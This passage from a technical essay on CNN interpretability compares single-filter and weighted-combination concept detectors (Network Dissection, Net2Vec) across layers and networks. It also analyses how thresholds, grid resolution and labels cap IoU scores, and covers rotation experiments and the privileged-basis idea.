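The two sets of scores aren't comparable, however. A texture label covers the whole image, and the score counts only images with that texture, so the filter can't fire outside the label. Its score is the share of those images' area on which it fires. A score of 0.47 for polka dots is still impressive, because the filter fires at only 0.5% of positions overall and about 94 times as often on polka-dotted images. But it also scores above 0.15 for five other textures, so it is far from exclusive to polka dots.

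### How many filters each category needs

Segmentation performance in conv5 peaks at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In classification, accuracy for most categories levels off by about 50 filters. Scenes get close to their best accuracy with about 15 filters, far fewer than materials need.

For materials and parts, segmentation performance drops when the detector uses more than eight filters. Since a larger sum can always give the extra filters a weight of zero, the drop must come from the fit, and it doesn't show that conv5 represents a material with eight filters. Fong and Vedaldi similarly explain that training with more filters is less stable and more likely to end at poor weights. They consider these two categories especially hard because parts are small and materials differ most from the objects on which the network was trained. Results from detectors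 that use all 256 filters therefore understate how well a weighted sum can outline materials and parts.

The high number for colours may mean that conv5 spreads colour information over many filters, but the threshold could also produce it. With eleven colour names, an average colour covers about 9% of all pixels, while each filter fires at only 0.5% of positions. Even if the filters never overlapped and never fired on any other colour, covering an average colour would take about 18 of them.

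Scenes may need few filters because a single object is strong evidence of the scene, as a bed is of a bedroom. There are also few images per scene, so extra weights would mostly fit chance details and accuracy would probably level off early anyway.

Concepts within a category also differ. Fong and Vedaldi plotted the segmentation scores of 20 common objects against the number of filters. "Airplane" and "sofa" keep improving with more filters. "Bird" and "cow" peak at a small number and then decline slightly, while "tvmonitor" declines a great deal. "Bottle" and "chair" score poorly throughout and get worse after the first filter. Fong and Vedaldi suspect overfitting and point out that the images of bottles and chairs come from more than one of the collections merged into Broden. The peak of 16 filters for objects is an average over these curves.

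### What people recognised in the filters

The results so far come from choosing a concept and looking for filters that detect it. Zhou and colleagues instead started from the filters, asked what each responds to, and sorted those whose meaning people could agree on by kind of concept. The last two rows of the table below give the remaining filters and the size of each layer.

| Kind of filter | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
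|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| No agreed meaning | 39 | 130 | 137 | 126 | 62 |
| All filters | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |

The totals match those Bau and colleagues report for AlexNet trained on Places205. The table therefore describes a network trained to recognise scenes, while the Net2Vec results above come from one trained to recognise objects.

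Because the layers differ in size, shares are more informative than counts. Colour filters make up 38% of conv1 but only 5% of conv5, while object filters rise from 2% to 45%. The share of texture filters stays between 17% and 21% in the first four layers, then falls to 9%. The colour result agrees with Net2Vec, even though the two networks had different tasks. Colour filters become rare in the same layers where detectors for other concepts improve.

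Material and part filters are rare in every layer, but conv5's eight material filters don't by themselves show that materials fit the layer badly, because Broden has only 32 materials. Conv5 has 114 object filters for Broden's 584 objects. At that rate, it would have about 6 material filters, 46 part filters and 91 scene filters. It has 8, 16 and 21. By this rough measure, materials have about as many filters as objects do relative to the number of concepts in each category, while parts and scenes have far fewer. The comparison isn't exact because the raters wrote their own descriptions and weren't limited to Broden's words.

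In conv5, raters accepted 86% of Network Dissection's automatic labels for scene filters and 75% for object, part and material filters, but only 39% for texture filters. They accepted 96% of the texture descriptions that other people had written, so the texture filters evidently had a meaning people could recognise, and the program often chose the wrong word for it. Counts of texture detectors that rely on automatic labels are therefore open to doubt.

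### Does the training task explain the pattern?

Zhou and colleagues propose that a network develops filters for the concepts that help with its task. The network might also discard other concepts. Fong and Vedaldi's remark about materials and ImageNet is consistent with this idea. If it is right, networks with different tasks should have filters for different kinds of concept.

Zhou and colleagues found more object detectors in networks trained on scenes than in networks trained on ImageNet, whose classes are objects. They argue that recognising a scene such as a kitchen requires detectors for several of the objects in it. Their decision to count different concepts may also contribute to this result, since ten filters for ten breeds of dog count as only one concept, "dog".

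Networks trained without human labels developed many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. The object detectors that did emerge seem to suit the networks' tasks. Some emerged in a network that predicts the sound accompanying an image, a task in which it helps to recognise people and cars. A network that learns to arrange the pieces of a picture also developed some detectors for objects and parts. Zhou and colleagues found many object detectors in a network they trained to write captions, and they attribute this to the rich descriptions in human language.

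A network trained to colour grey images has almost no colour detectors, because its input has no colour. Its filters can learn to respond to grass, which is usually green, but not to green itself. Zhou and colleagues take the lack of colour detectors as a sign that filters represent what the task requires, but this task requires more knowledge of colour than any of the others. The example doesn't show what happens to information that the task doesn't need.

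The best evidence comes from retraining a trained network on a new task. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained to recognise ImageNet objects and continued training it on scenes. A conv5 filter that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog filters began detecting horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures and corrals. The number of different object detectors fell at first and then kept rising. When Zhou and colleagues instead retrained a scene network on ImageNet, several filters became dog detectors and the number of object detectors slowly declined. Both networks started with a full set of trained filters, so these changes must come from the new images and labels.

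Even so, more than half of the conv5 filters kept their concept (139 of 256 in the first network and 135 in the second). Zhou and colleagues compared the old and new concepts of the 117 filters that changed in the first network. The two concepts were similar in shape for 47 filters, in texture for 31, in colour for 18 and in object type for 13. Only 8 filters showed no clear similarity. The concepts that get their own filters therefore depend on what the network learned earlier as well as on its current task.

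The training method also affects which concepts the filters detect. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet on scenes without it, more texture detectors and fewer object detectors emerged. Accuracy on the same task fell only from 50.0% to 49.2%, so a network can perform almost equally well with a different mix of filters.

Some concepts may lack a filter because the layer is too small. Zhou and colleagues tripled AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 filters, removed the fully connected layers and trained the network on scenes. Many more concepts had a detector, but accuracy was about half a percentage point lower, so the network evidently didn't need the extra detectors for its task. Using 1,024 or 2,048 filters did not significantly increase the number of concepts any further. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to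 separate more concepts, or that more concepts may not help it recognise scenes.

All these experiments count single filters, so they test axis alignment and provide little evidence about linear readability. A concept without its own filter may still be readable from a weighted sum of filters, as the large gains from combinations in self-supervised networks suggest. The evidence supports the claim that training determines which concepts get their own filter, but it doesn't establish that the network discards the others.

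### Five networks newer than AlexNet

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, counted detectors by category in the last convolutional layer of five networks from 2014 to 2019. They compared single filters with directions that a program finds without labels. The program sorts the points in filter space into clusters, with each point in as few clusters as possible, and uses the network's predictions to guide the search. Each cluster has a weighted sum and a cutoff that determine which points belong to it. Network Dissection then names the weighted sums in the same way as single filters, with its usual cutoff of 0.04.

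In each table cell, the first number is how many different concepts single filters detect. The second is how many different concepts an equal number of weighted sums detect, using the version of the method with the better segmentation scores.

| Category (concepts in Broden) | ResNet18, scenes | EfficientNet, ImageNet | Inception-v3, ImageNet | VGG16, ImageNet | ResNet50, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
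| Colour (11) | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Material (32) | 1 → 4 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| Part (234) | 8 → 10 | 11 → 14 | 5 → 15 | 14 → 14 | 5 → 5 |
| Object (584) | 43 → 66 | 29 → 62 | 42 → 85 | 34 → 40 | 34 → 45 |
| Scene (468) | 135 → 161 | 20 → 40 | 56 → 113 | 17 → 10 | 43 → 75 |
| Texture (47) | 17 → 22 | 9 → 18 | 34 → 38 | 23 → 19 | 29 → 30 |

For a ResNet50 trained on Moments in Time, a collection of short action videos, Doumanoglou and colleagues used an extended version of Broden with 210 action labels. Single filters detect 93 of these labels, and weighted sums detect 109.

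No single filter in any of the five networks counts as a colour detector. This continues the decline in AlexNet but probably exaggerates it, because a filter that fires at only 0.5% of positions can hardly score well on a concept as widespread as a colour. The weighted sums have learned cutoffs and so avoid this limit, yet they detect at most one colour per network. The search method may be responsible, because it places each point of ResNet18 in only 1.28 clusters on average, so a point on a red car will often belong to a cluster for cars but not to one for red things.

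Materials again look worse in absolute numbers than in proportion. In ResNet18, weighted sums detect 4 of the 32 materials (13%) and 66 of the 584 objects (11%), but only 10 of the 234 parts (4%). The proportions for materials and objects are also close in EfficientNet (9% and 11%), Inception-v3 (16% and 15%) and VGG16 (6% and 7%). There are so few materials that detecting one more or one fewer changes the figure by three percentage points, but these results give little reason to think that weighted sums are unable to detect materials in particular. Parts have a lower percentage than objects in all five networks. Textures have the highest percentage for single filters in each network, although the doubts about automatic texture labels also apply here.

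The pattern from AlexNet thus holds for colours and largely for parts, but the evidence that materials fit poorly is much weaker. Doumanoglou and colleagues examined only the last convolutional layer, so their results can't show whether the fit for colours also worsens gradually with depth in these networks.

The training task again affects which concepts the filters detect. ResNet18 and VGG16 both have 512 filters in this layer. ResNet18 was trained to recognise scenes, and its filters detect 135 different scenes, while those of VGG16 detect 17. In ResNet50, 348 of the 2,048 filters detect actions. The architecture or the size of the layer must also matter, since Inception-v3's filters detect 56 scenes and EfficientNet's detect 20, although both networks were trained on ImageNet.

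Counting detectors can give a very different impression from counting concepts, because many detectors can match the same concept. Of the 377 weighted sums in VGG16 that match some concept, 267 detect parts, but they cover only 14 different parts. The single filters also cover 14 parts, with only 48 part detectors. In ResNet50, 362 filters detect only 29 different textures between them.

In VGG16, the weighted sums detect fewer scenes and textures than the single filters do. This can happen because the method isn't fitted to any particular concept, so it may miss one that a single filter happens to match. Doumanoglou and colleagues also fitted weights to labelled examples of the concepts their method had found in ResNet18. These weights reached a mean IoU of 0.20, compared with 0.10 for the directions found without labels. A material or part missing from the table may therefore still be detectable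 in the layer using weights fitted to labelled examples.

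## How the scoring procedure lowers the scores of some concepts

A filter that responded only to red could still get a low score for "red". Network Dissection's threshold lets it fire at only 0.5% of positions, so if red covered 5% of all pixels, the filter could mark at most a tenth of them, and its set IoU would be at most 0.1. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network lacks the concept. The coarse grid, the number of images and the labels can also lower the score, and they affect some categories much more than others.

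### A ceiling on single filters

Suppose a concept covers a share $q$ of the $N$ pixels in the collection. The filter marks about $0.005N$ pixels. The overlap can't be larger than this mask, and the union can't be smaller than the concept, so for $q$ above 0.005

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{0.005N}{qN} = \frac{0.005}{q}.$$

This limit follows from the threshold that Bau and colleagues chose. Fong and Vedaldi kept that threshold but don't discuss the limit. The limit applies to both versions of the set IoU, because leaving out images without the concept removes none of the concept's pixels. It is approximate, because enlarging an activation map can change the marked area somewhat.

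The ceiling also makes the 0.04 cutoff for a "detector" much stricter for some concepts than for others. The last column shows the share of a filter's marked area that must lie on the concept for the filter to pass.

| Share of all pixels that the concept covers | Ceiling on the set IoU | Share of the mask that must lie on the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
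| 9.1% (average colour) | 0.055 | 74% |
| 20% | 0.025 | cannot pass |

The eleven colour names together cover every pixel, so each covers one eleventh of the pixels on average. A colour with that coverage can score at most 0.055. A colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can't have a detector, however well a filter responds to it.

The ceiling doesn't explain every low score. In conv1, the best filter for "grey" scores 0.0038, according to Fong and Vedaldi's supplement. If grey covers a fifth of all pixels, its ceiling is 0.025, and the filter reaches only 15% of that. Even if every pixel were grey, the ceiling would be 0.005, which is still above the filter's score. No single filter in that layer seems to match "grey". "Red" scores 0.098, so it can cover no more than about 5% of the pixels, and its ceiling is higher than the average colour's.

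Very rare concepts have the opposite problem in Network Dissection. A filter has to fire at 0.5% of positions even if the concept covers far less than that, and the extra positions enlarge the union. The highest possible score is then about $q/0.005$, provided the filter fires about as often in the images that count towards the score as in the others. For example, a concept that appears in one image out of a hundred and fills 1% of each image it appears in covers 0.01% of all pixels. Its highest possible score is about 0.02, which is below the cutoff. Fong and Vedaldi avoid this problem by counting only images that contain the concept.

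### Combinations raise the ceiling

The segmentation detector in Net2Vec has no bias and only values above ½ count, so it can mark a grid position only if at least one filter fires there. Each filter fires at 0.5% of grid positions, so a detector with $F$ filters can mark at most $F \times 0.5\%$ of them. It can reach this maximum only if no two filters fire at the same position. If the filters fire independently of each other, it can mark at most a share of $1 - 0.995^F$.

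| Filters | Positions covered, no overlap | Positions covered, independent firing | Ceiling for an average colour, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.055 |
| 8 | 4% | 3.9% | 0.44 |
| 16 | 8% | 7.7% | 0.88 |
| 128 | 64% | 47% | 1.00 |
| 256 | 100% | 72% | 1.00 |

This limit can only partly explain why colours need 128 filters to reach their best segmentation scores. If each filter fired on a different part of the same colour, far fewer would be enough. There must be other causes, such as filters that fire together or respond to several colours.

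Enlargement also loosens the limit as measured in pixels. Suppose one grid position has a value of 0.73 and all its neighbours have 0.5. Bilinear interpolation gives values above 0.5 nearly all the way to the neighbours, so the single position marks a square two grid steps wide, or four times its own area. Eight filters could therefore mark up to 16% of the pixels. The effect is smaller where filters fire at adjacent positions, since a block of 3 × 3 positions grows to only 1.8 times its area.

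Single filters don't get this extra area. Fong and Vedaldi enlarge a single filter's map of ones and zeros and keep the values above 0.5, which shrinks a lone position to about 61% of its area. Some of the advantage of combinations may therefore come from larger masks rather than better weights. Fong and Vedaldi report in their supplement that a single filter can score differently with a fitted weight than without one. A positive weight changes nothing at the grid positions, so a likely reason is that the two maps are enlarged differently.

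Schwalbe found that test scores stayed the same without thresholds, but she tested body parts, which are small enough for the ceiling to have little effect, so her result doesn't show how much the ceiling matters. A direct test would be to fit weights for the eleven colours with and without thresholds.

### Small concepts on a coarse grid

The weighted combinations can fail on very small concepts, which cover less than 1% of the image on average. Fong and Vedaldi attribute these failures to the low resolution of later layers and to a size-weighted loss that is hard to minimise.

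A square object that covers 1% of an image is 1.3 grid steps wide in conv5. If masks could consist only of whole grid squares, the best possible IoU for this object would be 0.59 in a favourable position and 0.42 if the object lay equally across four squares. On a 7 × 7 grid, these values would be 0.49 and 0.12. Interpolation gives the masks finer edges, so these aren't strict limits, but they show how much the grid alone can lower a good detector's score.

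Resolution can reverse the ranking of two networks. VGG16's last convolutional layer, with 14 × 14 positions, outlines concepts better than GoogLeNet's, with 7 × 7, but an earlier GoogLeNet layer with 14 × 14 positions outlines them better than VGG16's last layer. Someone who compared only the last layers might conclude that GoogLeNet represents the concepts less well.

The loss creates a second difficulty for small concepts. As before, $1-\alpha$ is the average share of an image that the concept covers. Suppose that, judging by the filters that fire, a pixel belongs to the concept with probability $p$. The expected cross entropy at this pixel is

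$$-\alpha p \log M - (1-\alpha)(1-p)\log(1-M),$$

which is lowest when

$$\frac{M}{1-M} = \frac{\alpha p}{(1-\alpha)(1-p)}.$$

$M$ is above ½ exactly when $p > 1-\alpha$. A detector with ideal weights for a concept that covers 1% of the pixels in its images would therefore mark every pixel with more than a 1% chance of belonging to the concept. The formula without logarithms gives the same cutoff.

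A threshold of 1% is far too low for the set IoU. Adding a pixel to the mask raises a score of $J$ only if $p/(1-p) > J$, where $p$ is the probability that the pixel belongs to the concept. At a score of 0.2, $p$ must be at least 17%. Marking pixels with probabilities between 1% and 17% therefore lowers the score, although the loss rewards the detector for doing so. The loss does not have this problem for a concept that covers 30% of its images.

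Parts are usually smaller than the objects they belong to, so the grid and the loss both tend to lower their scores. Schwalbe's scores for body parts improved after she switched to a Dice loss, which fits this explanation, although she changed other settings too.

### Few images and inconsistent labels

Classification doesn't require outlining the concept, so the concept's small size matters less and the number of images matters more. Fong and Vedaldi looked at 133 concepts for which the combination classified worse than the best single filter in conv5. Of these, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, and all but one had fewer than 100.

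The figure of 103 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other concepts are just as rare. The single exception is more informative because it means that almost no concept with at least 100 training images fails. Colours and materials have far more images than that on average. Small samples can therefore explain poor results for scenes and rare objects, but probably not for most materials or colours.

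The scores are also unreliable when a concept has few images. Suppose a validation set has six images with the concept and six without, and the detector is right 80% of the time in the long run. Its accuracy on these twelve images could easily be anywhere from 58% to 100%, so comparing the scores of two such detectors is a poor way to tell which one is better.

More images don't help if their labels follow different rules. This may be the problem with "bottle" and "chair", whose images come from several collections, although Fong and Vedaldi don't say how the labels differ. If one collection labeled only the bottles that stand out and another also labeled the small ones on a shelf, no set of weights could match both sets of labels.

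The supplement by Fong and Vedaldi contains some pairs of labels that show how large the effect of labels and images can be. In each pair, the same filter is the best one for two labels with almost the same meaning:

| Layer and filter | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| conv1, filter 27 | doors (0.120) | door (0.007) |
| conv1, filter 37 | leaves (0.191) | leaf (0.052) |
| conv4, filter 44 | bus (0.097) | autobus (0.039) |

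The filter and its threshold are identical within each pair, so the difference must come from the images and how people labelled them. "Leaves" may refer to foliage that fills much of the picture and "leaf" to smaller patches. If two different concepts had a gap this large, readers could easily mistake it for a difference in how well the network represents them.

Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, except for 29 that were too general, such as "machine" for "car", but "bus" and "autobus" remained separate. Separate labels for the same object lower scores in their version of the set IoU, which includes all images with object labels. If half the total bus area is labeled "bus" and the other half "autobus", a perfect bus detector scores only 0.5 for "bus", because the "autobus" half counts as a mistake. Fong and Vedaldi's version leaves out images that don't contain the label being scored, so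 it avoids most of this loss.

### Descriptions outside the list of labels

A fixed list of labels can also make a filter that consistently detects one concept appear to detect several. Filter 248 in conv5 scores between 0.15 and 0.28 for "labyrinth", "swirly", "bicycle", "steering wheel" and "paisley". Judging by the images, Fong and Vedaldi think it responds to circular, swirly patterns, which Broden has no obvious label for.

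Researchers can avoid this by scoring descriptions that nobody has labelled in advance. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describe 19 studies in a common form and compare where their labels come from. Some studies use human annotators. Others ask a model whether a description fits each image, or have a model generate new images from the description. These methods could test "circular, swirly patterns" as easily as "bicycle".

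The wider vocabulary has two drawbacks. First, an image generated from the word "sofa" may also contain a cat, but its only label is "sofa". Oikarinen and colleagues consider labels from generated images inherently incomplete, which favours descriptions that are too narrow. Second, the image studies in their overview that rely on models for labels all score whole images, so they can help establish what a filter responds to, but not whether it fires on the sofa or on the carpet in front of it.

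### Sanity checks for scores

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scoring metrics by taking neurons with labels that describe them well and making the labels worse in two ways. The Missing Labels Test removes half of the positive labels at random, as if a filter that detects all dogs had a label for only some of them. The Extra Labels Test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, as if the label for a dog filter were "animal". A good metric should give a lower score in both tests. It passes if the score falls for more than 90% of neurons, both real neurons and simulated ones that match their concept perfectly.

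| Metric | Score falls with missing labels (real neurons) | Score falls with extra labels (real neurons) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | fails |

Only five of the 18 metrics pass, including cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which accounts for all possible cutoffs.

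Recall here means the share of a neuron's strongest responses for which the description is correct. Oikarinen and colleagues put the Mechanical Turk check by Bau and colleagues in this group, because the workers saw only images with strong responses. For a neuron that responds to dogs, "dog" and "animal" would do equally well in such a check, since both describe every picture of a dog. Some of the 71% of conv5 labels that the workers approved may therefore be too broad.

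Fong and Vedaldi measure classification accuracy on equal numbers of images with and without the concept. This appears to correspond to balanced accuracy, which hardly changes when a rare concept loses labels. Suppose dogs appear in 1% of images and half of those images lack the label. A perfect dog detector is then counted as wrong on only 0.5% of the images without the label, and its balanced accuracy falls from 100% to 99.75%. Its IoU over whole images would fall from 1 to 0.5. Missing labels are therefore much more likely to explain a low IoU than a low classification accuracy.

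Passing both tests doesn't make IoU values comparable between concepts. The tests compare good and bad labels for the same neuron, and the simulated neurons are active exactly as often as their concept occurs, so the ceiling never limits their scores. With the 0.5% threshold, a filter that fires only on an average colour scores 0.055. If half of that colour's pixels lost their labels at random, it would still score 0.052. For widespread concepts, the score therefore barely changes when a label is too narrow.

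In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose correct label they already knew, such as those in a network's final layer. They measured how consistently each metric scored correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation reached 0.88, while IoU reached 0.81 even with its threshold tuned for each setting. They suspect that turning responses into yes-or-no values discards useful information and that no single threshold suits every neuron. The loss could be larger in Broden, where some concepts cover thousands of times as many pixels as others.

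Replacing IoU with correlation would not be enough if the threshold stayed. For two yes-or-no variables, one true at 0.5% of pixels and the other at 9.1%, the highest possible correlation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.005\,(1-0.091)}{0.091\,(1-0.005)}} \approx 0.22.$$

A perfect colour filter would still look poor next to a perfect filter for a concept that covers 0.5% of pixels.

### Comparisons that would identify a real misfit

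To test whether the threshold is responsible, researchers could fit the weights to the filters' actual responses, add a bias, and score the result by correlation or AUPRC without choosing a cutoff. They could also keep the yes-or-no responses but set each filter's threshold so that it fires as often as the concept occurs, which raises the maximum possible score to 1 for every concept. If colours then scored as well in conv5 as objects do, the threshold would have caused the gap.

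A fair comparison would match parts with objects of the same size, such as an eye that covers 1% of the image with a distant bird that also covers 1%. Researchers could also reduce the labels to the 13 × 13 grid, with each position recording how much of it the concept covers. Edges that the layer can't represent would then no longer lower the detector's score.

Sample size also needs to be matched across concepts. Each concept could have the same number of training and validation images, with several random draws to show how much the scores vary by chance. For concepts with many images, such as wood, it would also help to increase the number in steps. If accuracy is still rising when all the images are in use, the score understates how well a weighted sum can detect the concept. For "chair", training on one source collection and testing on another would show how much of the problem comes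 from the labels.

Materials would be the most interesting category to test this way. Most have plenty of images, so a small sample is unlikely to explain their low scores. If "leather" still scored lower than objects of equal size after all these changes, that would be good reason to think it fits the filters poorly and to try a non-linear detector next.

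## Rotation experiments: are single filters special directions?

Fitted weights usually beat the best single filter, but that leaves open whether a filter is any better than a weighted sum with random weights. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, concluded that it isn't. They looked for the images with the largest response along a direction $v$,

$$x' = \arg\max_x \langle \phi(x), v \rangle,$$

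where $\phi(x)$ is the list of a layer's responses to image $x$. If $v$ lies along an axis, these are the images that most excite a single unit. If $v$ is random, they are the images that most excite a random weighted sum. Szegedy and colleagues tried both on a network that reads handwritten digits and on AlexNet. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a unit.

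They judged this by eye, from short rows of images. One row for a single digit unit contains 0s, 5s and 6s, which they describe as sharing a round lower stroke. Such descriptions are made after seeing the images, and a viewer can find something in common in almost any ten images. The top images for any direction also tend to look alike, because images with similar activations get similar responses along every direction. If one image is near the top, its close neighbours probably are too.

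### Rotating conv5

Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison using labels instead of a viewer's impression. They multiplied the responses $f(x)$ of the 256 conv5 filters in an AlexNet trained on Places205 by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates filter space without stretching it. They drew $Q$ by filling a 256 × 256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers and applying the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which turns the columns into perpendicular unit vectors. This method makes every rotation equally likely.

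Each coordinate of $Qf(x)$ is a "rotated unit", a weighted sum of all 256 filters with random weights. Bau and colleagues scored these units with Network Dissection in the same way as ordinary filters. The rotated units detected 80% fewer different concepts than the filters did, which suggests that typical directions in filter space match concepts less well than single filters do.

The rotation doesn't remove any information. Let $g$ be the part of the network that follows conv5, and define a new version of it, $g'(r) = g(Q^\top r)$. Because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix,

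$$g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^\top Q f(x)) = g(f(x)).$$

The rotated network therefore makes exactly the same prediction for every image, although its units match far fewer concepts.

Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated responses. They took an AlexNet trained on Places365, froze its layers up to the pooling step after conv5, and retrained the fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy was 50.3% before retraining, 51.9% after retraining without a rotation and 51.7% after retraining with one. The similar accuracy is unsurprising, since the first fully connected layer computes weighted sums and can absorb the rotation into its weights.

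A full random rotation leaves hardly any of the original axes in place, so Bau and colleagues also tried smaller ones. Every rotation $Q$ of a 256-dimensional space turns 128 planes at right angles to each other, each through its own angle. Bau and colleagues used a Schur decomposition to find these planes and angles, then computed intermediate rotations $Q^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, that turn each plane through a fraction $\alpha$ of its angle. For example, if $Q$ turns one plane by 60° and another by 100°, $Q^{0.5}$ turns them by 30° and 50°. The number of concepts detected fell as $\alpha$ increased.

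Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet. The concept count fell in both, but it fell further in the Places365 network, which had started with more concepts.

The 80% figure depends on the cutoff for counting a filter as a detector. A filter whose set IoU drops from 0.05 to 0.03 stops counting, while one that drops from 0.25 to 0.05 still counts, so the loss of overlap could be larger or smaller than the loss of detectors. The count after rotation is still a fifth of the original, so some random directions match concepts well enough to pass, though far fewer than filters do.

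Zhou and colleagues also compared the best filter with the best rotated unit for each of five concepts. For most concepts, the filter had both better top images and a higher IoU. For "head", the rotated unit's top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the filter's. This probably explains why Szegedy and colleagues, who looked only at top images, saw no difference.

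### Random combinations and fitted ones

The rotation result is compatible with Net2Vec, even though rotated units do worse than single filters and Net2Vec detectors do better. Both are weighted sums of filters, but Net2Vec learns its weights from labelled examples of one concept, whereas the weights of a rotated unit are random.

Random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given concept vector. Even the best of 256 rotated units typically reaches a cosine similarity of only about 0.18, an angle of 80°. If the ideal concept vector puts equal weight on $m$ filters and none on the others, its cosine similarity to each of those filters is $1/\sqrt{m}$.

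| Filters that share the concept equally | Best single filter | Best of 256 random directions | Ideal fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

With four filters, the best filter does much better than the best random direction but much worse than the fitted weights, so both findings hold for the same concept in the same layer. The table also suggests that most concepts are not spread evenly over 32 or more filters, because rotation would then have made little difference instead of causing the 80% drop. The table is only a rough guide, because cosine similarity predicts detection well only if the filters' responses are uncorrelated and vary about equally.

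Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, observed something similar with pairs of units. They added the standardised responses of each pair of units in a layer and compared the sum with the better of the two. Most sums were less interpretable than the better unit, but a good fraction were more interpretable, so selecting combinations for interpretability can improve on single units. Units that were already easy to interpret gained the least.

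### Which detectors survive a rotation

Net2Vec's two kinds of detector respond differently to a rotation. The classification detector applies weights $w$ and a bias $b$ to the list of the filters' average responses, $\bar a$. After a rotation, the averages become $Q\bar a$, and the weights $w' = Qw$ give

$$w'^\top Q\bar a + b = w^\top Q^\top Q \bar a + b = w^\top \bar a + b.$$

The lowest possible loss and the best possible accuracy therefore stay the same. This also holds with a penalty on the squared length of $w$, since rotation doesn't change a vector's length. It doesn't hold with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights or a limit on the number of filters, because both depend on the axes. Rotating AlexNet would not change Net2Vec's classification results when the detector uses all filters, at least with ideal weights, but it would change how many filters seem necessary to detect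 a concept.

The segmentation detector first turns each response into a 1 or a 0, which breaks the invariance. In an example with two filters and four positions, the concept appears only at position A. Each unit's threshold is set so that the unit fires at one of the four positions. A 45° rotation gives $r_1 = (a_1 + a_2)/\sqrt2$ and $r_2 = (a_2 - a_1)/\sqrt2$.

| Position | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Original filters that fire | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Rotated units that fire |
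|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (concept) | 4 | 0 | first | 2.83 | −2.83 | none |
| B | 0 | 5 | second | 3.54 | 3.54 | both |
| C | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | none |
| D | 1 | 1 | none | 1.41 | 0 | none |

Before the rotation, a weight of 1 on the first filter detects the concept perfectly. Afterwards, thresholding makes A look the same as C and D, so no weights can separate A from them. The unthresholded responses still distinguish A, since $r_1 - r_2$ is 5.66 at A and at most 1.41 elsewhere.

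Net2Vec's segmentation scores therefore measure linear readability only after a step that depends on the filters' axes. Fitting the same detector to several random rotations of conv5 would show how much this dependence matters. If the scores dropped sharply, that would mean the original scores partly reflected alignment with the filters.

### Why training might favour the axes

A weighted sum favours no particular set of axes, but ReLU acts on each filter separately. Researchers call the axes of such a layer a privileged basis, meaning that something about the network makes its representations more likely to line up with individual units. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) credits the term to Elhage and colleagues (2022).

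Klindt and colleagues explain the effect geometrically. With two filters, ReLU leaves a point unchanged if both values are positive and moves it to zero if both are negative. If only one is positive, the point lands on that filter's axis, so (3, −2) becomes (3, 0). With three filters, one of the eight combinations of signs leaves the point unchanged, one moves it to zero, three put it on a plane containing two axes, and three put it on a single axis. If a filter is often the only active one, it alone has to represent the points that land on its axis.

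From this, Klindt and colleagues predicted that filters that tend to be active alone would be easier to interpret. They found that the more closely a unit's activity followed the average activity of the others, the less interpretable it was. This supports their explanation but doesn't establish it, because a unit that responds to many unrelated things will also be active alongside many others.

Training conditions can weaken the alignment. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but interpretability decreased significantly. Batch normalisation rescales each filter's responses separately during training. They suspect that this "whitens" the responses and makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. This explanation is still a guess, since batch normalisation doesn't remove correlations between filters, as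 true whitening would, and the ReLU still acts along the original axes.

### Superposition

According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer stores more features than it has filters by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is anything the network represents, even if no English word matches it. Klindt et al. and O'Mahony et al. both take the hypothesis from Elhage et al.

Suppose feature $k$ has strength $z_k$ and a direction $d_k$ of length 1. The layer's responses are the sum $a = \sum_k z_k d_k$, and reading along the direction of feature $j$ gives

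$$d_j^\top a = z_j + \sum_{k \ne j} z_k\, d_j^\top d_k.$$

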